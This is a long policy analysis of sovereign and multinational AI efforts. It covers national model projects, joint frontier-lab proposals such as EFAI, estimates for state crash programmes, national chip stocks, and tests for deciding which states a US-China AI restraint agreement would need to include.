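Countries that adapt open models depend on a few companies, which could stop releasing them. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, said this year that the company's Muse Spark model was unsuitable for open release in its existing form, and Alibaba has hinted at keeping more of its work closed. Meta has since released an open version of Muse Spark, but no government has a say in whether such releases continue.

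That worry helps explain why more governments are training their own models again. The index listed 21 from-scratch projects as of June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of them are far behind the frontier and that about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Most are therefore smaller than Luminous was in 2022. Parameter count is a crude measure, and better data now gets more out of each parameter, but these projects are not attempts to catch up with the frontier.

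Public computing grants also seem to have changed little since BLOOM. Germany's OpenGPT-X project received around two million hours on public supercomputers, about twice what BLOOM used, and produced a 7-billion-parameter model called Teuken. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Teuken Model Card and multilingual benchmarks* says better results would need more data and computing capacity.

Small models can still be worth having. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the public model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model did this better than Meta's Llama Scout. A two-year lag is not a failure if a model is meant for this kind of work.

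### Learning stages or dead ends

A more hopeful view, which has much to support it, is that BLOOM, Luminous and Falcon were practice, and that China's companies also began by copying. Almazrouei and colleagues describe Huawei's PanGu-Alpha, from 2021, as a reproduction of GPT-3. DeepSeek released its first general-purpose model in November 2023, two months after Falcon 180B. The model had 67 billion parameters, and training it on 2 trillion tokens took about 8 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of the compute used for Falcon 180B.

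Thirteen months later DeepSeek released V3, which was among the best open models in the world, while the largest Falcon model of that month had 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek overtook TII without ever using more compute on a single pretraining run. V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than Falcon's.

DeepSeek's advantage was that it could work on its models without interruption. Its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought about 10,000 A100 chips before the United States banned their sale to China, so the researchers could run experiments every day instead of waiting for a grant. Largely the same team trained three generations of models in thirteen months, correcting faults in each generation when it built the next.

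A developer's actions in the year or two after its first large model are therefore the best evidence of whether it is learning. A developer that is learning trains again from its own weights or from scratch, keeps most of its senior engineers, and trails the frontier by fewer months with each release. If the team has enough compute for experiments, compute per model matters less, as DeepSeek's record shows.

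Aleph Alpha and TII fail this test because both moved to much smaller models, and Aleph Alpha partly switched to Meta's models. BigScience also fails, although France benefited from the people who joined Mistral. Their contribution was probably modest, because Mistral's founders already knew how to train large models. Abu Dhabi paid for the same kind of experience, but much of it moved to Paris.

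Mistral passes because its Large 4 scored far above the model it had released ten months earlier. SK Telecom seems to be learning so far, since its second model beat A.X K1 with less compute. Most of the 21 projects in the index are too new to judge. An early clue is whether the budget already covers a second and third model when the first appears, as Japan's five-year grant to Noetra nominally does.

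## Joint frontier projects by several states

Several countries working together would have more of the money, staff and users that the earlier national projects lacked. The June cut-off of Anthropic's models made a joint frontier project look more urgent, but governments have so far provided very little funding for one.

### The proposals

Within days of the cut-off, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment, set out the most detailed plan in *The Moonshot* (2026). His argument that a state needs its own frontier model at almost any price depends on two conditions. The best models must give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and Washington must be too erratic for any ally to count on buying access.

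Leicht proposes a coalition of democracies because no middle power could pay for a frontier project or withstand American pressure alone. He would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea could join later, but he doubts they would be reliable members because they need American security guarantees. The coalition would own a new company, organised like the leading American developers, that would absorb the best teams from Mistral, Cohere and others.

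Leicht does not expect this to happen. He says readers can take the essay either as a plan or as proof that the idea is hopeless. In *Import Imperatives*, he called middle powers "exceedingly unlikely" to develop frontier systems.

*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a guest article on the OECD's AI website, is more hopeful and makes the best economic argument for pooling. It compares training a model to writing a book and running it to printing copies. Countries could share the large fixed cost of training, then each run the model on its own machines under its own laws.

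The article's evidence that the resources already exist is weaker. According to the article, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but that figure includes people who moved to California long ago. The article also projected five European gigafactories by 2027, whereas Brookings now expects the first in about mid-2028.

### What governments have signed

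On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It combines public computing capacity with private investment (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The laboratory has more than €1 billion in initial funding and should open in the second quarter of 2027 (Telecompaper, *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*). Private partners have promised €800 million over five years (Libnanews, *Intelligence artificielle*, 2026), or €160 million a year, which is less than Anthropic spends on compute in two days.

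Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), a summary written by AI agents, adds that EFAI will get 100 million chip-hours a year. That is enough to run about 11,400 chips all year, three times as many as Mistral used for Large 4. If they were H100s and were all used to train one model, they would reach 10^26 operations in a little over eight months. But EFAI will be a non-profit laboratory that studies new designs, such as models of the physical world. Leicht calls such projects "long shots", because a company with far more compute would probably find a better design first.

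Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has also looked to Europe. *As Trump's America goes it alone on AI* (McElroy, 2026) linked his September visit there to the search for a way around American AI policy. On 30 October, Carney and the EU's leaders launched the Canada-EU Alliance for the Future. The *Joint Statement* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) promises closer consultation on foreign policy and more integrated supply chains in sectors that both sides choose. A joint laboratory would fit into such an alliance, but it would need its own budget and rules. The most concrete link so far is a commercial one, the planned merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha.

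Other European projects have more money but are aimed at industry. Nineteen EU countries plan to put more than €10 billion into industrial AI (Krempl 2026, *Europe's billion-euro offensive*). At the Paris meeting that launched EFAI, Mistral and ASML agreed to develop computing capacity for advanced models, and 80 companies presented projects worth more than €3 billion in total (Hürriyet Daily News, *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*).

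### The pooled budget

The table below lists the main public commitments of a plausible group of states, though most of the money is promised rather than spent. It counts all the public money in the EU's gigafactory tender, up to €10 billion according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), as French and German. This overstates their share, because other member states will receive some of it.

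| State | Programme | Public money | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Germany | EU gigafactories | €10 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Japan | Noetra, over five years | ¥1 trillion | $6.2 billion |
| South Korea | Frontier AI project | 4.7 trillion won | $3.5 billion |
| Canada | Cohere stake and compute strategy | C$3.6 billion | $2.6 billion |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI unit | £500 million | $0.7 billion |
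| Total | | | about $25 billion |

The total would cover Anthropic's compute bill for seven or eight months, or buy the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre but not the servers, buildings and power. The table leaves out national research programmes and most public supercomputers, which would probably add several billion dollars.

A budget of $25 billion over four years is about $6 billion a year, or a sixth of what Anthropic spends on compute. By the lag formula, that share gives a delay of about six months, compared with almost eleven for Japan's money alone. This assumes that the group's budget grows as fast as Anthropic's. If it stayed flat while Anthropic's compute spending quadrupled every year, the delay would reach fourteen months after two years.

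Pooling these budgets could therefore fund a good model, though one behind the frontier, but only if the governments gave up their present plans. Japan wants models for factories, South Korea wants its own national model, and much of the gigafactory capacity will serve paying customers.

Leicht's estimate for actually reaching the frontier is twenty times larger, at roughly $500 billion over four years:

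| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three million chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Energy subsidies and other payments to limit domestic opposition | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Buying existing developers | $25 billion |
| Renting compute until the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Access to American coding agents | $3 billion |

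He admits the figures are rough. The staff estimate looks high, since $40 billion of it would pay 3,000 people more than $3 million each a year. He expects to match in cash what American companies pay in shares.

The compute estimate may be too low. It assumes five to six gigawatts, at $46 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. OpenAI has since secured eight gigawatts at its Ohio campus alone, though most of that capacity will open after 2028.

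The six countries could afford the plan, which would cost $125 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of their combined output. Germany alone set up a €500 billion infrastructure fund in 2025. But governments would have to put up most of the money before they knew whether the model would work.

### Soil and chips

Leicht would spread the data centres over several countries, partly because each government will want some of the spending at home. Finland and Canada could build quickly, and France has spare nuclear power. He points out that Germany built liquefied gas terminals within ten months during the 2022 energy crisis. Even so, he expects the project at first to rent chips and take over public supercomputers.

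Nobody has yet trained a frontier model across several governments' machines. France's national computing agency and the University of Bristol are researching ways to train a shared model while each centre keeps its own data.

The chips would come from Nvidia wherever the data centres were built, and the US government could require an export licence for them. Leicht proposes threatening to withhold supplies that American chip companies need, such as ASML's lithography machines or Korean memory. He expects Nvidia to lobby for the project because it depends on those supplies.

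The plan in guywj's *The Future's Not Set* is weakest on leverage over the chip supply chain. The coalition he thinks most likely to form has ASML but not South Korea's memory makers, and ASML relies on light sources made in San Diego. He notes that ASML gave the Dutch almost no leverage in earlier talks on export controls, because the United States could apply pressure in defence, finance and trade.

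The project would also need American coding agents until it had built its own. Leicht reports that Anthropic already limits the use of its best models for developing rival ones.

### Control, access and quitting

Leicht would give the company's founders full control of technical decisions. Each government would appoint a senior official, with an expert staff, to handle relations with the project. Brookings would require a supermajority for large spending decisions, so no single member could block them.

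Brookings favours giving members rights to the computing and the models in return for their contributions. Leicht would also let other countries buy guaranteed access, without giving them a vote. Neither arrangement settles whether members receive the model's weights or only use it over a network. If each member holds a copy, as the article on the OECD's site implies, each can adapt the model for its armed forces, and a thief needs to break into only the least secure member to steal it.

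The United States would probably try to split the group by offering one member data centres or exemptions from export controls. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain initiative that includes the EU, Japan and South Korea. According to Brookings, the draft ruled out joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. The draft was mainly about a Chinese organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a joint laboratory.

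Leicht wants members to commit most of their money in advance, so that a country that quits loses its stake. Brookings would also bind members through public purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, so spending 1 percent of that on the project's products would bring in €20 billion annually.

Airbus is the usual model for joint projects between states. France and Germany founded it in 1970 as a business to deliver aircraft, with government loans and airline orders. Britain left the project in 1969 and rejoined in 1979, and Airbus did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

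CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better model for sharing costs. Twelve European states founded it in 1954, and its members pay according to national income for machines that none would build alone. But CERN publishes its results, which have little direct commercial or military value, so its members have never had to decide who may use something as powerful as a frontier model.

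### Whether middle powers should try

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that most states can train frontier models. They recommend that states negotiate guarantees of access, secure national control over how models run, and use open-weight models as a fallback. They support pooling computing and skills within a region, but not to race to the frontier.

Others want middle powers to concentrate on using AI. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argues that middle powers could lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. Forethought, a research group, suggests that they host data centres for American developers in return for guaranteed access. It thinks the developers would welcome this because sites abroad would strengthen their position in disputes with their own government. But such a guarantee is worth little if Washington forbids the company to honour it,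 as it did in June.

The Carnegie paper by Winter-Levy and his co-authors makes the answer depend on how fast AI advances and how large the frontier premium is. These two variables give four scenarios. The paper defines Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large premium, and the names of the other three suggest where they belong:

| | Small premium | Large premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
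| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

If frontier models are only slightly better than cheap open ones, building one jointly would waste money. If they are much better but progress is slow, a coalition might have time to catch up. In Chokepoint World, a coalition would need its own model most, but the leaders would be getting further ahead, there would be little to copy, and the United States would have the strongest reasons to withhold chips.

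Progress is fast while the premium is moderate, with the best open models trailing by several months, so a $500 billion project is hard to justify now. A cheaper joint follower could still be useful. Leicht disagrees, arguing that a follower is useless if the United States locks up its best models, and that buying access is better if it does not. But restrictions can be partial or temporary, as they were in June. During such restrictions, a follower would keep hospitals and ministries running, and its owners would not depend on China's willingness to publish models.

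guywj's alternative is for middle powers to pool their chokepoints and bargain for access first, and build a model only if that fails. Since both plans need the same coalition, this is a sensible order. Its drawback is that the price of catching up rises while the talks go on.

### One more frontier developer

A successful joint project would add a developer to the frontier, which would make a restraint agreement between the United States and China harder. But if the project absorbed Mistral, Cohere and other national teams, inspectors would have one new developer to watch instead of several. Governments would also own the project, so they could promise to stop it, which Britain cannot do with Google DeepMind.

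However, the rules that keep members from quitting would make the project harder to stop. A government that had irrevocably handed over its money could not halt a training run by withholding funds, and the other members could outvote it. Members with copies of the weights could also continue the work on their own. The founding agreement would need to bind the whole project to any limit on training that its members accepted and specify who could order the project to stop.

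*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making a joint project part of the system of restraint from the start. A partnership led by the United States would train frontier models for its allies, while an international agency would check each country's rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Unlike Leicht's project, which would compete with American companies, this one could replace them.

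EFAI is small enough to settle these questions early. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory tests of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The Commission also backs EFAI, and could press for both in the laboratory's rules before the laboratory has a model to test.

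## Latent capability and crash programmes

EFAI will open in the second quarter of 2027 at the earliest, and it does not aim at the frontier. A government that felt it could not wait might instead order a crash programme, a state-directed effort to reach the frontier as fast as possible and at almost any cost. How long that took would depend mostly on what the country already had when it decided.

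Nuclear specialists have studied a similar question for decades. A state has nuclear latency if it has the materials, equipment and experts to build a weapon quickly but has not built one. Japan is the usual example because it has reactors, separated plutonium and excellent engineers, and commentators describe it as one turn of a screwdriver from the bomb. Lists of latent states often include Germany, the Netherlands, Canada and Brazil. Latency does not imply a wish for weapons. Most of these states acquired it through civilian nuclear power, though a few governments have deliberately kept the option open, which specialists call hedging.

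A state has latent capability in AI if it has not built a frontier model but could do so quickly once it decided to. Chips are roughly analogous to fissile material in a nuclear weapons programme. In 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, but making a working weapon would have taken much longer. Similarly, a state with a large stock of chips could do the computing for a frontier model in weeks but still need a year or more for the rest of the work.

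Unlike a nuclear weapons programme, a crash programme in AI has to aim at where the frontier will be when the programme ends. A bomb design from 1945 would still work, so a state that sets out to build a nuclear weapon knows exactly what it has to achieve, but a model that matched the frontier of 2023 would now be well behind.

### From the decision to the model

No state has run such a programme, so the durations below are rough estimates based on how long similar work has taken companies and governments.

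| Stage | Rough duration | What extra money does |
|---|---|---|
| Taking control of chips | 1 to 4 months | Very little |
| Finding power | None at a running site, up to 12 months elsewhere | Buys generators, but not a quick grid connection |
| Gathering a team | 3 to 6 months | Speeds up hiring |
| Choosing a recipe | 2 to 4 months | Buys more experiments at once |
| Pretraining | 1 to 5 months | Shortens it almost in proportion |
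| Later training | 2 to 4 months | Shortens it somewhat |
| Fixing failures | 3 to 6 months | Pays for a second attempt in parallel |

A state can secure chips and power while it recruits the team, so together these stages take only as long as the slowest one. A state with suitable chips in a powered building might have its model in about eleven months. One that had to find a site and ran into trouble at every stage would need more than two and a half years.

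A government can take legal control of the chips quickly, as Britain showed by passing its steelworks law in a day. Using them for a frontier training run is harder, because the government needs administrators who can operate the machines, and most of the chips must be in one building or a few closely linked ones. Moving 40,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) would mean moving some 550 liquid-cooled racks that weigh more than a tonne each. xAI said it installed its first 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days in 2024, but it had new chips, a willing supplier and no former owner opposing it.

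The same 40,000 chips draw about 80 megawatts. A new site takes 22 to 42 months in the countries that Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared, though they note that OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in thirteen. A government in a hurry would avoid the queue for a grid connection. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) reports that new transmission lines take four to eight years in advanced economies, while a company can install gas turbines within weeks. The government could also take over a closed factory's grid connection. Europe 2031 notes that Germany and Poland have old industrial sites with gigawatt-scale connections.

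The team can be small. Motif had fewer than 30 people and Moonshot about 300. But probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people in the world could contribute to this research, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of them work for the companies the state is trying to catch up with. High pay brings some of them sooner, but a new team still has to learn to work together on its first large training run.

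The recipe is the set of decisions the team makes before the main training run, such as the model's size and design, the mix of data and how fast the model learns. The cheapest approach is to copy what DeepSeek and Moonshot have published and test it on small models. A large cluster lets engineers run hundreds of these tests at once, but they also have to collect and filter trillions of words, which takes months of careful work.

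After pretraining, the team trains the model to follow instructions, to reason at length and to use a computer. Extra chips help less at this stage, because each round builds on the results of the one before. Chips break routinely, which delays training by hours. A bad training recipe causes a much longer delay, because its faults may appear only at full scale, or when a rival publishes a better one, as happened to BLOOM. The team then has to pretrain again. A state with 200,000 chips could guard against this by training two different designs at once.

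### The arithmetic of a training run

Pretraining is the one stage whose length is easy to calculate:

operations = chips × 10^15 per second × utilisation × seconds

The 10^15 is the speed of one H100 in operations a second, and utilisation is the share of that speed that a real run achieves. At 35 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents do 3.5 × 10^19 operations a second and pass 10^26 in about 33 days. In 150 days they do 4.5 × 10^26, slightly less than the 5 × 10^26 used to train Grok 4, the largest run that Epoch AI knows of. A thousand H100-equivalents reach 10^24 in about 33 days.

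SK Telecom's utilisation was a little over a fifth of its chips' peak speed, and at that rate the five weeks become seven and a half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* defines an H100-equivalent by the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers, 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second, and notes that most frontier runs probably use 8-bit numbers. A team that managed to do so could instead cut the five weeks to about two and a half.

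The chips are affordable. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so the 80-megawatt cluster would cost about $3 billion, less than the South Korean government plans to spend on its frontier project.

A team with a very good training recipe needs far fewer chips. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, which 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform in 19 days. The Swiss model Apertus used about as much compute on a machine of about that size, but it is much weaker. Even allowing for its team's restrictions on data, this suggests that the work done in the months before and after pretraining matters more than the pretraining run itself.

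### Chips on national soil

*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) put the world's stock of AI chips in May at about 20 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the stock grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate it would now be about 33 million. If countries other than the United States and China still hold 18 percent of it, they have roughly 6 million between them.

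Governments could direct only a small part of that supply. For each state, the table lists the best-documented stock of chips that the government or a local company could plausibly use for one model. It counts a Blackwell chip as 2.5 H100s and assumes 35 percent utilisation.

| State | Stock | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | G42's first approved purchase, if complete | 87,500 | 40 |
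| Saudi Arabia | First phase of HUMAIN's cluster, if delivered | 45,000 | 75 |
| France | Mistral's site near Paris, once full | 34,500 | 95 |
| Germany | JUPITER | 24,000 | 140 |
| Russia | All chips in the country (a guess) | 20,000 | 165 |
| India | H100s in the public pool | 12,900 | 255 |
| Switzerland | Alps | 10,750 | 310 |
| Japan | SoftBank's cluster, once expanded | 10,000 | 330 |
| Israel | Nebius's site | 10,000 | 330 |
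| South Korea | Chips lent to the three national teams | 7,500 | 440 |
| United Kingdom | Isambard-AI | 5,450 | 605 |

Canada's public clusters are too small to list, and Cohere rents capacity from an American company. South Korea is in a much better position than the table shows, because Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver are buying most of the 260,000 chips that Nvidia promised. The stocks in the table add up to about 270,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5 percent of the total outside the United States and China. Google DeepMind alone had between 1 million and 2.5 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

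Most of the rest, including in Britain, probably belongs to American cloud companies. Xie and colleagues project that Britain's AI data centres will use 8.1 terawatt-hours in 2030, 28 times as much as in 2024. That implies about 0.29 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 33 megawatts, which would run some 22,000 H100s. If Britain's stock has grown as fast as the world's since then, it now has about 150,000, nearly thirty times as many as Isambard-AI. In the Emirates, the first phase of Stargate UAE would add 250,000 under American operators.

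If Europe, including Britain and Norway, has five percent of the world's stock, that would be 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Europe 2031 also puts European capacity at 2 gigawatts by the end of this year, which gives about 2.4 million if European sites are as efficient as Colossus 2. Most of these chips are in the Nordic countries, which nobody expects to build a frontier model. The largest foreign sites that Epoch AI names are in Malaysia, which has no frontier developer either.

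National totals are uncertain by a factor of two or three, and sometimes more. Epoch AI estimates that its database of sites covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79, and most of those sites are American. Xie and colleagues catalogued 9,946 data centres but found direct public evidence of AI hardware or purpose at only 181. They judged the others by power, cooling and similar features, and left unclear cases unresolved. The choice of method greatly affects the results for South Korea. Xie and colleagues estimate that the United States, China and South Korea together used 45.5 of the world's 57.2 terawatt-hours of AI electricity in 2024, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major AI chip site known to be running in South Korea. The choice of unit can also double a figure. Europe 2031 gives China 11.5 percent of world compute measured in gigawatts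 but only about 5 percent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips use more power for the same amount of compute.

Planned data centres could change the ranking of these states. Epoch AI's 2025 list includes a gigawatt site for Reliance in India, due in 2027, and another in France that would serve Mistral, due in 2028. Each would hold more than a million H100-equivalents and could perform 10^26 floating-point operations in about three days.

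### If the leaders stop

A crash programme gets harder as the leaders keep building. Colossus 2 has about 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, 15 times as many as the cluster in the example above. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If this continues, a state that needs two years to finish its programme will face a rival with a cluster 160 times as large as its own.

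If the United States and China agreed to a pause, a state running a crash programme would only have to reach the level at which they had stopped. That would still be a lot of work at first. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, so the largest runs today may take around 5 × 10^27 operations, ten times as many as Grok 4. With the same methods, 100,000 chips would need four and a half years to complete a run of that size.

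But methods improve, and Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall threefold each year. After two years of such progress, the same 100,000 chips would need about six months. A single invention can also bring years of progress at once. They cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the operations needed 7.2-fold. Their proposed agreement would therefore restrict research as well as computing. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require approval for those above 10^22, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips would reach 10^22 operations in three weeks but take over five and a half years to reach 10^24. A country that refused to sign could ignore these limits and keep looking for better methods.

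A state could also start from an existing model. Thousands of people could have copies of Kimi K3, and no agreement could recall them. At one byte per parameter, K3 fits into the memory of about 35 H100s. The frontier reached K3's level in about February, so a state that downloaded it today would begin some ten months behind and could go straight to the later stages of training. The gap is smaller in hacking, where Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. A state might also try to steal a finished model.

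A pause could help outsiders hire researchers and buy chips. Researchers whose work had become illegal in California or Beijing might take jobs in Paris or Abu Dhabi, and Nvidia would have fewer customers at home. Export controls could block the chip sales more easily than the hiring. However, a pause would also leave outsiders with nothing new to copy.

### "Likely in a couple of years"

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the agreement worldwide, the next closest actor would catch up "likely in a couple of years". They add that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence, so these estimates cover only the time needed to catch up.

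Its only support is a citation to a web page, which Scher and his co-authors consulted in October 2025. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*, plots the best model from each country over time but contains no forecast. It charts the capital spending of major technology companies, but not the money, chips or researchers available to each country. A reader can use it to measure how long ago American models passed the current level of France or South Korea. This lag equals the catch-up time only if the follower keeps up its own rate of progress after the leaders stop.

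The same method gives a shorter time when applied to evidence from late 2026. Motif 3 was at least five months behind the leaders when it appeared, and Mistral Large 4 was between eight months and a year behind. But neither company has trained at anything close to the leaders' scale, and the leaders also have stronger models that don't appear on any public chart.

xAI's history is a better guide. Elon Musk announced the company in July 2023, and it had 100,000 H100s running by September 2024 and a frontier model in July 2025. A newcomer has therefore reached the frontier in two years, with billions of dollars, experienced researchers from the leading laboratories and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips. The stage durations above give a range of about one to two and a half years. "A couple of years" is therefore a reasonable guess for a state that already has a good team, such as France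 or South Korea, although the citation does not support it. For most other states it is probably too short.

### What would slow a state down

Published papers describe the training methods that worked but seldom the dozens that failed, so an engineer who has seen a large training run go wrong can save a team weeks. xAI's founders included people who had gained this experience at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government can draft its own citizens, as Israel does with reservists, but few countries have citizens with that experience.

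A state that seized foreign-owned chips could have trouble maintaining and running them. Without spare parts, a cluster might lose up to a tenth of its chips a year, or roughly a quarter over the longest programme in the range above, which a determined state could tolerate. Losing the software that runs the site would be worse. A growing share of the world's compute also consists of chips that companies design for themselves. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, perhaps as much compute as all of Europe has. A government that seized a Google data centre would get chips its engineers had probably never used and management software that Google could shut off remotely.

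Large sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI finds them on satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and substations, and then checks building permits. It warns, however, that it may miss many sites under 100 megawatts, and the cluster in the example is only 80 megawatts. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without any visible fans. Satellite images also don't show whether the chips inside a known data centre are running models for customers or training a new one.

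The seizure would be much easier to detect than the training. An American owner would report it within hours, and Washington could stop exports, support and software almost a year before even the fastest programme produced a model. A state that used only its own chips could keep the programme secret for longer, but most states have few chips, as the table shows.

A state that knows a goal is achievable may still take years to reach it. The Soviet Union began its crash programme in earnest in August 1945, knowing that an atomic bomb was possible and with detailed intelligence about the American design, and tested its first one four years later. In AI, every newcomer to come near the frontier since 2023, from xAI to Moonshot, has been a private company in the United States or China.

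## Which states a restraint agreement has to include

A restraint agreement needs to include any state that, if left outside, could reach the frontier by itself or help someone else get there. Such a state might already have a developer, host the chips, make parts for them, take in researchers who can no longer work at home, or order a crash programme later. Negotiators would have to agree on a test for a frontier state, and different tests produce very different lists.

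### Five tests

A treaty could use any of these tests, or several together:

- Compute: a developer with its headquarters in the state has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.
- Chips: the state has more than 100,000 H100-equivalents on its soil, whoever owns them. A cluster of that size passes 10^26 operations in about a month.
- Supply: companies in the state make an input to AI chips that buyers could not replace within a few years.
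- Speed: the state could complete a crash programme within two years, if the leaders had stopped.
- Control: the state's government or investors can make a frontier developer start or stop work.

The table applies them to the thirteen states whose prospects the earlier sections weighed, and to the Netherlands and Taiwan, which matter as suppliers.

| State | Compute | Chips | Supply | Speed | Control |
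|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | No | Unclear | No | Probably | No |
| Germany | No | Unclear | Yes, optics | No | No |
| United Kingdom | Only if Gemini counts as British | Probably | No | Possibly | In part |
| United Arab Emirates | No | Probably | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Not yet | No | No | No |
| South Korea | No | Soon | Yes, memory | Probably | No |
| Japan | No | Unclear | Yes, materials and equipment | Unlikely | No |
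| India | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Russia | No | No | No | No | No |
| Canada | No | Unclear | No | Unlikely | No |
| Israel | No | Unclear | No | Unlikely | No |
| Singapore | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Switzerland | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Netherlands | No | Unclear | Yes, lithography | No | No |
| Taiwan | No | Unclear | Yes, chip manufacture | No | No |

Beyond the United States and China, only Britain arguably meets the compute and control tests. British ministers could stop DeepMind's work in Britain but not Google's work on Gemini elsewhere. SoftBank and the Gulf funds cannot give orders to the American companies they have invested in.

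Nobody publishes how many AI chips most countries hold, so a treaty that relied on the chip test would first need a register of chips. Of the five states that meet the supply test, only South Korea could also build a frontier model soon.

The speed test comes closest to measuring what negotiators want to know, but it depends on judgement, and governments would argue over the results. Being listed as a frontier state would probably bring a vote as well as inspections, so some governments would lobby to be included.

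### How the list grows

The compute test is the easiest to write into a treaty, so its threshold deserves the most attention. The next table lists the states that each threshold would add, based on the largest model that each state's developers are known or likely to have trained. It leaves out Gemini. It also leaves out Saudi Arabia, because there is no reliable estimate for its models.

| Threshold (operations) | States added, outside the United States and China |
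|---|---|
| 10^26 | None |
| 10^25 | France (Mistral Large 4) |
| 10^24 | Switzerland (Apertus), the UAE (Falcon 180B), Japan (the National Institute of Informatics' model), South Korea (A.X K1), probably Russia (GigaChat Ultra) and Canada (Command A+) |
| 10^23 | India (Sarvam 105B), Germany (Luminous), Israel (Jurassic-1), the United Kingdom (Gopher) |
| 10^22 | Singapore (SEA-LION) |

Lowering the training-compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^24 operations increases the number of third states on the list from zero to seven. Not all seven are serious contenders. The United Arab Emirates, for example, qualifies through a 2023 model that nobody would choose today. Under a strict 10^26 threshold, however, it could be hard to count even China.

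The list would also grow if the threshold stayed where it was, because better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Suppose that need falls by a factor of r each year. The number of H100-equivalents that could match today's 10^26-operation run in about a month is then, after t years:

chips needed = 100,000 / r^t

Scher and colleagues use r = 3, so the number of chips needed falls threefold each year. After one year, 33,000 chips would be enough. G42 in the Emirates, HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia and Mistral in France would each have that many if their existing orders and sites were complete. After two years the requirement drops to 11,000, and Germany, Russia and India each have more than that. After three years it is 3,700, and Britain's Isambard-AI would have enough. With Epoch AI's best guess of r = 10, the requirement would fall to 3,700 in under two years. None of these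 states would need to order more chips, though most would still need a team that could use the ones they have.

An agreement could restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose, to slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, but it could not count on stopping that fall. A compute threshold therefore works better as a limit on what anyone may train than as a rule for membership. The limit has to be low and may have to drop further, and if the same threshold decided membership, the agreement would soon have to include most rich countries.

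### A council of two

In their draft agreement, Scher and his co-authors ask every state to obey the limits but initially give a vote only to the United States and China. These two states form an Executive Council, which decides by consensus and appoints the head of a technical body that carries out inspections. Each council member can veto the technical body's decisions. The council's members pay for the budget. They may add other members and invite other parties to their discussions, but they can amend the agreement without anyone else's consent.

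The draft's limits would reach far beyond the two leaders:

| Rule | Limit | Examples it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training | Above 10^24 operations | Mistral Large 4, Apertus, A.X K1 |
| Ban on further training of existing models | Above 10^23 operations | A large effort to improve Kimi K3 |
| Advance approval and monitoring | Above 10^22 operations | Sarvam 105B, the first large SEA-LION |
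| Registration and monitoring of clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Seven Nvidia Blackwell chips in one room |

Approval would require inspectors from both the United States and China to be present at the site and agree in writing before training could start. If the draft had been in force last year, Sarvam would have needed a Chinese official's signature to train a model for India. The Indian government would find that very hard to accept.

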